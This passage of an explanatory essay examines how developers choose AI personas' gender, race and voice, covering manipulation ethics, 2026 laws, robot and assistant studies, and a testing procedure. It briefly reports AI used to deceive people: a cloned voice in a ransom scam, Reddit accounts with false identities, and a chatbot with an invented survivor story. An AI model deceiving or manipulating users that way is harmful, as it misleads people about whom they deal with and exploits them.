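Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. Nautilus describes a Californian mother who wired $5,400 to a man who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter and played her a recording in the daughter's voice, when the daughter was actually at work. The scam imitated a specific person, which is far more powerful than matching a listener's age or accent.

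### When choosing a cue is manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Under this definition, lying is one way to manipulate, but a company can also manipulate people without saying anything false.

The definition suggests a three-part test for personas. An operator's choice of cue is manipulation if it is meant to change a user's decision, the cue gives the user no good reason to decide that way, and the user does not know why the operator chose it. By this test, an insurer manipulates a customer if it secretly matches its caller's timbre to hers because that sells more policies, but not if it lets her pick a voice from a menu.

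The argument that all secret matching is manipulative starts from the fact that a voice is not evidence of whether a policy is good value. If the voice changes the customer's decision, it bypasses the customer's reasons. The company knows this because it measured the effect, but the customer has met only one persona and can't compare it with others. Software that keeps whatever works will also tend to find the people who are easiest to influence.

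However, every voice has some pitch and accent, so it will carry cues even if the designer refuses to choose them. People also match personas for good reasons. Clinics try to offer patients a doctor of the gender they prefer, and few would call that manipulation. In Lahore, a feminine verb form made one woman willing to ask about her menstrual health. The cue affected her behaviour in a way that served her own purposes, and a rule against all cues that affect behaviour would forbid it.

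The second argument is right that influence alone is not the problem, but it does not justify secrecy or a conflict of interest. The woman in Lahore wanted information, and the chatbot gave it to her. An insurer that matches voices to raise sales has a goal that the customer may have no reason to share. It could show good faith by telling her, "We chose this voice because people like you buy more when they hear it." If the insurer is unwilling to tell her this, it probably expects her to object.

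A voice similar in timbre to the listener's own may still influence them after the company discloses the match. A company could test this by telling a random half of its customers how it chose the voice and comparing sales between the two groups. If the effect persists among those who were told, customers need both the disclosure and a way to switch voices.

By this standard, the Reddit accounts were manipulative, whether or not the false identities changed anyone's mind. The screening chatbot is harder to classify. Langevin and colleagues wanted women to have a test that could save their lives, and participants knew they were looking at a chatbot. Its survivor story was untrue but deceived few people, if any, though the women's objections suggest it was still a mistake.

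### The rules in force in late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly regulated whether an AI reveals that it is an AI, and what harm it causes.

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | People must know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
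| California bot law (SB 1001) | 1 July 2019 | Bans bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote |
| California companion chatbot law (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Requires disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, with extra duties for minors |
| California health title law (AB 489) | 1 January 2026 | Bans AI from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice |
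| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Requires a notice that the companion is not human, repeated every three hours in long conversations |
| Utah mental health chatbot law (HB 452) | 7 May 2025 | Requires disclosure and restricts advertising based on what users write |
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews | 21 October 2024 | Bans fake reviews and testimonials, including those from people who do not exist |

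Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulative personas. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems that have this effect as well as those whose makers intend it, so a company whose software targeted confused customers could not defend itself by saying it never intended this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

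The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. It would probably not cover a voice matched to the user that persuades them to buy a slightly worse phone contract, but it would cover a cloned voice that tricks a mother into paying a ransom.

A second part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again if the systems distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. An insurer that used a grandchild's voice to sell useless policies to confused elderly people could break this rule. The rule refers to the user's age, not the persona's, and does not list race or gender.

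Another part bans the use of biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. A company therefore may not infer a customer's race from her voice and then choose a persona to match. The ban does not cover sorting by gender or age. It also does not cover guessing race from what someone has written, as the Reddit researchers did, because that does not use biometric data, although European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin and political opinions.

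Article 50 would require accounts like the Reddit ones, if run commercially, to identify themselves as AI. California's older bot law would not cover most of them, because they weren't selling anything or trying to influence a vote. Liv's label would largely satisfy both laws, since neither requires an AI's life story to be true once users know it is an AI.

Some American rules cover particular false biographies. The Federal Trade Commission's rule would apply if a company sold a product with a testimonial from an invented cancer survivor. The commission can also act against businesses that make false claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. California's health title law could apply to a chatbot called "Dr Ebony". Utah's law bars companies from using what people tell a mental health chatbot to customise how it presents advertisements to them,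 which could include the choice of persona.

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls, so companies generally need a person's consent before using one to call them. The ruling does not cover how the voice may sound.

None of the rules in the table directly regulates a persona's apparent gender, race or age, or requires a company to say why it chose them. An American company whose customers have stated their race on a form could give its sales assistant a Black face for Black customers and a white face for white ones. If it labelled both as AI, it would meet the disclosure rules without telling anyone that the other face existed.

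## Whether developers should choose demographic cues deliberately

The law rarely regulates an AI's apparent gender, race or age, so the developer usually decides. Leaving the cues out does not entirely avoid the decision, because many people picture AI as White and, for many tasks, as male. Developers have roughly six options.

| Option | Aim | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The persona that tests best | More sales, use or satisfaction | Can repeat the stereotypes of the people tested |
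| A persona that contradicts the stereotype | Weaker stereotypes | Some users may like it less |
| An ambiguous or neutral voice | No gender cue | Many users hear a man or a woman anyway |
| A choice left to the user | Comfort and freedom | Users' choices can follow stereotypes |
| A plainly non-human form, or no persona | Little for a stereotype to attach to | Loses the benefits of a human-like manner |
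| Random variation among users | A balanced mix, and data on each cue | Some users get a persona they dislike |

### The persona that tests best

Companies usually argue that customers should get the voice they like most. Amazon, for example, has said its research found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant. UNESCO disputed this in its 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could*, citing studies in which most people preferred low-pitched masculine speech, or preferred a male voice for authoritative statements and a female one for help.

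Customers' preferences also depend on what they are used to. In the late 1990s BMW recalled a car in Germany because so many drivers complained about taking directions from a female-voiced navigation system. A company that followed only its customer tests would have to give those drivers a male voice. Widder argues that roboticists should resist exploiting gender norms even when exploiting them makes a robot work better in the short term. A carmaker could reply that its job is to get drivers home. That reply is stronger when a familiar persona helps people use something they need than when it only raises sales.

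Test results can also mislead by chance. Suppose a company tries ten voices on 1,000 customers each, and the true purchase rate is 10% for every voice. The highest rate among the ten will typically be about 11.5%. The company should therefore test the winning voice again on new customers before drawing any conclusion about men's and women's voices.

### Whether female assistants teach people to expect deference from women

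UNESCO's main objection, which Vijeyarasa also raises, is that people may carry habits they form with obedient, female-voiced assistants over to real women. In 2019 most assistants sounded female by default. UNESCO's report cites Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher who studies unconscious bias, as saying that the more a culture links women with assisting, the more people will see real women as assistants and penalise those who don't behave that way. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* quotes Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director of gender equality, saying that "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices".

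The report took its title from Siri's answer to a sexist insult. When the news site Quartz tested four leading assistants in 2017, they mostly joked, deflected or thanked the user. About 17,000 people signed a petition asking for firmer replies, and the companies removed some of the worst existing ones. By April 2019 Siri answered the same insult by saying it did not know how to respond.

UNESCO had good evidence of how assistants behaved, but much less evidence that their behaviour changes how people treat women. It cited a survey in which some people named Siri or Alexa as a female leader in technology. Going by the figures, only about 1% of respondents did so, and some of them may have been joking. UNESCO recommended research on whether gendered assistants affect behaviour offline. Perugia and Lisy later identified a similar research gap, on whether stereotyping a robot affects attitudes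 to people.

A company could help fill that gap by giving new users a male or female voice at random and measuring their attitudes to women a year later. It would need about 6,300 people per voice to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. That effect would be tiny for one person, but it could matter across a billion users.

Defenders of female voices say that familiar personas help people accept useful services and that users should decide for themselves. They also say, correctly, that the evidence of harm is thin, but the evidence of benefit is thin too. Perugia and Lisy concluded that gender is "more harmful than useful" as a design feature, because it encouraged stereotypes without making people like or accept robots more. Asking new users to pick a voice takes little effort, so even weak evidence may be enough to justify ending the female default. Withdrawing female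 voices altogether would take a choice away from users and would need much better evidence.

### A female robot that answers back

A developer could keep the female persona and change how it behaves. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues tested this on 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school (*Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, 2021). The pupils watched a video of a female robot, Sara, encouraging two young people to study robotics. Sara said it especially wanted to work with girls, since "the future is too important to be left to men". One of them, a young man, then insulted the robot. In the version for older pupils, he added that girls should be in the kitchen.

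Each pupil saw one of three replies. In the control version the robot said, "I won't respond to that", which was one of Siri's replies to insults in 2020. In the argumentative version it argued that teams with both men and women make better robots. In the aggressive version it called the young man an idiot (or stupid, for younger pupils) and said it would not want to work with him anyway.

Girls found the robot more credible when it argued or hit back verbally than when it declined to respond. The replies had no clear effect on how boys saw the robot, but giving a reason may have reduced boys' bias about girls and computing. With 41 to 57 boys per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller increase or decrease in how much boys liked the assertive robot.

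The experiment had no male robot, so it cannot show that the benefit came from contradicting a stereotype about women. Pupils may respect anyone who answers an insult. The result is still evidence that an assertive female persona need not lose credibility, which is the commercially important point. It is in slight tension with weak evidence from the study of robots that refuse requests, which suggested that men dislike stern refusals from a female robot.

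Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, repeated the experiment with 225 adults at universities in Sweden, the United States and Japan, countries that ranked 5th, 30th and 120th for gender equality in 2021. They again found that answering the abuse made the robot more credible, whatever the participant's gender, country or earlier bias. But there were only about 25 people per reply in each country. With so few, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in effect between two countries only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so the reply could still work much better in one country than in another.

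Research in South Korea by Chin and colleagues points towards a gentler reply. They found that empathetic answers made abusive users feel the most guilt, and that people liked the agents that gave such answers best. Winkle and colleagues object that these answers were nearly always apologies, and that a female agent apologising to its abuser repeats the stereotype of the tolerant woman.

Another difference is that Chin's participants were the abusers, while Winkle's were onlookers. Chin's result may therefore be the better guide when someone insults a smart speaker alone in their kitchen. In a classroom, the effect on the people watching matters more.

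### Voices meant to have no gender

In March 2019 a group of organisations led by a communications agency released Q, a voice meant to sound neither male nor female. Its makers tested it on more than 4,000 people. Q speaks at 145 to 175 hertz, and two thirds of that range lies below the usual range for women, so it must also rely on resonance and intonation to sound neutral.

An average rating can make a supposedly gender-neutral voice look more neutral than it is. If listeners rate a voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female), an average of 3 could mean that everyone heard an ambiguous voice, or that half heard a man and half heard a woman. In the second case, every listener can still apply gender stereotypes to the voice. Developers should therefore report how many people chose each answer. The problem is real for Apple's Quinn, a supposedly neutral voice that listeners tended to hear as female.

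Wording can also undo the effect of a neutral voice. UNESCO noted that male versions of assistants tended to give definite quantities, such as "five", while female versions said "a few" and used more personal pronouns. Focus groups found a male voice reading a female script unsettling and untrustworthy. A neutral voice would need a script that fits neither stereotype, which may be difficult to write in a language such as Urdu because of its grammar.

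Winkle and colleagues cite a suggestion that ambiguous gender can make human-like robots seem eerie. They conclude that people will go on gendering robots "whether we like it or not", so designers should use gender in ways that do not reinforce stereotypes. This does not follow for every product, because people may insist on giving a humanoid robot a gender but hardly think about a text chatbot's. Kai, a text-only banking chatbot, has an ambiguous name. When customers ask whether it is male or female, it tells them that it is a bot and steers them back to banking.

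### Sparrow's dilemma about race

Contradicting the stereotype raises a separate problem for race. *Robotics has a race problem* (Sparrow, 2019) argues that designers of human-like robots go wrong whether they make only White robots or make robots of other races too.

Of the 125 human-like robots in Sparrow's sample, 82 were entirely or almost entirely white in colour and another 8 were mostly white. If people see these robots as White, the industry is putting robots of a single race in homes and hospitals. Sparrow compares this to a lack of diversity on television, which can undermine equality and suggest racism even if nobody intended it. In practice, a White police robot could also seem provocative in a Black American neighbourhood, and patients might trust a robot less if it seemed to be of a different race from their own.

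Sparrow recommends robots that people will struggle to assign a race, either because they are blue or green or because they do not look human. He prefers this to the more obvious remedy of making some robots Black, Brown or Asian. Robots do what people tell them to, so in his view a human-like robot represents a person as a slave. Given the history of slavery, a Black robot that fetches and cleans would repeat a racist image.

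The practical worry has little experimental support so far, since matching an agent's race to the user's has had small or inconsistent effects on trust. The moral argument depends instead on the claim that showing people as slaves is disrespectful or changes how we treat one another. Sparrow says the paper has no room to argue for either claim at length.

Christoph Bartneck, who worked with Sparrow on the shooter experiments, warns against seeing race everywhere and remarks in Scientific American that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine". Sparrow agrees about washing machines, but the two disagree about machines with heads and arms. Even then, Sparrow thinks that which of these machines people see as having a race is an empirical question.

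Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, accept the dilemma but think it has other solutions. They worry that giving up human-like design would lose some of the trust it can create. To show that racial cues can help, they cite the first study of counselling chatbots matched to the user's race, and say the benefits were especially large for Black participants. The larger analysis in Liao's dissertation found effects only among White participants, so this is a weak reason to keep the cues.

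Their alternatives come from fiction. One is to criticise the stereotype openly, as the television series *Westworld* does when Maeve, an android played by a Black actress, escapes the role that the park's owners gave her and leads a revolt. This would be hard to do with a real product such as a hotel's cleaning robot. The other is to give dark-skinned machines the powerful and intelligent roles that fiction has usually reserved for White ones, as the film *Outside the Wire* does with its clever, morally complex android soldier.

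A developer could apply the second idea by giving a Black persona to an AI tutor, doctor or financial adviser, though the idea works less well for a robot that carries luggage. A tutor, doctor or adviser still serves its users, but it also corrects them and sometimes refuses their requests, which makes it fairly unlike the image of a slave.

A company could also use robots of several races equally often in every job. This would answer the complaint that all robots are White, and it would avoid a fleet in which White robots teach and Brown ones serve drinks. It would also resolve the objection to Black robot servants if the objection is only that Black figures serve more often than White ones. But if any Black figure built to obey is an insult, an equal mix would only make the insult less frequent.

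A robot's colour may not determine how people perceive its race. Tesla's Optimus is mostly white with a black head. Some critics thought the 2021 concept evoked blackface and a controllable Black servant. Sparrow, who sees the robot as White, told Scientific American that Tesla had probably avoided an all-white design so that it could defend its choice.

### Letting users choose

People chose the robots themselves in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025), the research on robot colours and jobs that Scientific American described. In the first experiment, 421 Americans chose a robot for a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field. The four available skin tones came from photographs of real faces.

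The silver and teal robots got about half of the choices, when random picking would have given them a third, and each was on average about twice as popular as each skin tone. People seem to have liked having a colour with no racial meaning. This supports Sparrow's proposal and suggests that a company could adopt it without disappointing most customers. Jiangen He thinks people use the neutral colours to avoid a sensitive choice as robots become more human-like.

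The other choices show the drawback of letting users decide. Light robots were most popular for the hospital, where very few people chose the dark one, and dark robots were chosen most often for the construction site and the sports field. If hospitals and builders ordered robots this way, their robots would reproduce the stereotype even though no designer had planned it. However, these participants were choosing a worker for a public place. Someone choosing a voice for a personal assistant has a stronger claim to follow their own preferences, and the choice affects other people less.

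Offering a choice of voices also has little effect if users never find the setting. In 2019, changing Siri's voice required going through several menus. UNESCO's researchers found many accounts of women who had replaced a female voice with a male one, but none of a man who had done so. People who write about their settings are not representative of all users, and most users probably kept the default voice.

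*The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* recommends letting users customise tone, age and gender, and telling them clearly when an assistant is trying to persuade them. Users need the disclosure as well as the choice, because a customer who picks a pleasant voice for weather forecasts has not agreed to let the company use that voice to sell insurance.

### Letting chance choose the default

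Random variation has received the least attention of the six options, but it combines well with user choice. Suppose a company randomly gives half of its new users a male voice and half a female voice, and lets everyone switch. If 30% of those given the male voice switch and 10% of those given the female voice switch, 60% of users end up with a female voice. If everyone started with the female voice and 10% switched, 90% would end up with it.

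With the random default, the company could also learn what its users want. If 90% of people keep a female default, that could reflect a preference or just inertia. But if users are assigned a voice at random, and 30% switch away from the male voice while 10% switch away from the female one, they prefer the female voice, though much less strongly than the 90% suggests. The company could also compare complaints, abuse and mistakes between the voices, because chance decided who started with which.

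Some users will be uncomfortable with the persona they start with, as the woman in Lahore might have been if her chatbot had used masculine verbs. Where an unsuitable persona could put people off a service they need, the developer should ask users which persona they want before the first conversation. The persona should also stay the same once a user has it, since a voice that changed every day would be confusing.

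### What companies and governments have done

Companies have slowly moved from giving their assistants a fixed female voice towards letting users choose. In April 2019 Siri was female by default in 17 of its 21 languages, and male in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. Apple did not explain the difference. Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana had no full male version. In 2021 Apple began asking new English-speaking users to pick a voice during setup, and Amazon gave Alexa a male option. By 2024 Alexa offered a male and a female voice in each of a few accents, and Google Assistant had 12 voices. Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant still offered little variety in age.

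Offering more voices does not guarantee that male and female voices get balanced roles. In a Google television advertisement from 2018 and 2019, a female-voiced assistant took its user's instructions, and a male voice then phoned a restaurant and made the booking on its own.

Governments also choose personas for AI systems. In January 2025 Albania launched Diella, an assistant that helps citizens use the state's online services and was later shown as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement and help end corruption in it. Putting a female figure in charge of public money contradicts one stereotype, but the persona repeats another because the figure began as a helper and cannot disobey the government that runs it.

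Diella's face and clothes don't help citizens judge whether a contract went to the best bidder. The avatar's national dress might make a decision feel more trustworthy or more patriotic, and people who lost a bid might find it harder to object. A government could test this by showing citizens the same decision with and without the avatar. UNESCO proposed that public bodies use their buying power to demand a balance of male and female voices, but this would not settle whether an official decision needs an avatar at all.

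### A procedure for choosing

If a health service wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, the developers should write down, before any testing, why the chatbot needs a persona and what result would make them change the persona. That female voices are standard is a weak reason. A stronger one is that patients with embarrassing symptoms may talk more freely to a woman, because the developers can test this and could tell patients about it.

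Developers should then find out how people perceive the chatbot without added cues, since it may already seem male or female. Perugia and Lisy recommend this baseline test, followed by a check of each version. Asking patients to name or describe the chatbot is better than asking for its gender, because the direct question prompts them to give it one. Developers should also look at the answers themselves, not only at whether two versions differ. Perugia and Lisy point out that, in the drink-mixing game by Ghazali and colleagues, ratings of the male and female robots differed significantly, but on average people did not place them in different gender categories.

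The main test should assign patients at random to several versions, including one with no persona, and use several voices for each gender so that one charming speaker doesn't skew the results. It should measure satisfaction, how much patients disclose, and how often they accept correct and incorrect advice, because a persona that makes patients accept a wrong dose is a bad choice even if they love it. Developers can test responses to incorrect advice safely by using imaginary cases and explaining the test straight afterwards.

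A result of "no difference" is useful only if it is precise. If about 40% of patients accept an incorrect answer, the developers need about 740 patients per version to estimate the difference between two versions to within 5 percentage points. To get the same precision for each of four equally large groups of patients, they need about 2,950 per version.

Developers should decide in advance which groups of users to compare, because a persona could help young women and put off older men without changing the average. Widder, like Perugia and Lisy, recommends recruiting non-binary people, whom most earlier studies left out. Widder also suggests measuring experience with technology, so that researchers don't mistake an effect of familiarity for an effect of gender.

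If one version clearly helps patients without increasing their mistakes, the developers have a good reason to use it. If the versions do equally well, the developers can drop the persona or offer a choice with a random default, since a stereotyped persona would gain them nothing. Either way, they should record their reason, the results for each group and who approved the decision. They should repeat the test whenever they change the voice or the underlying model, because either change could alter who patients think they are talking to and how often the advice is wrong.
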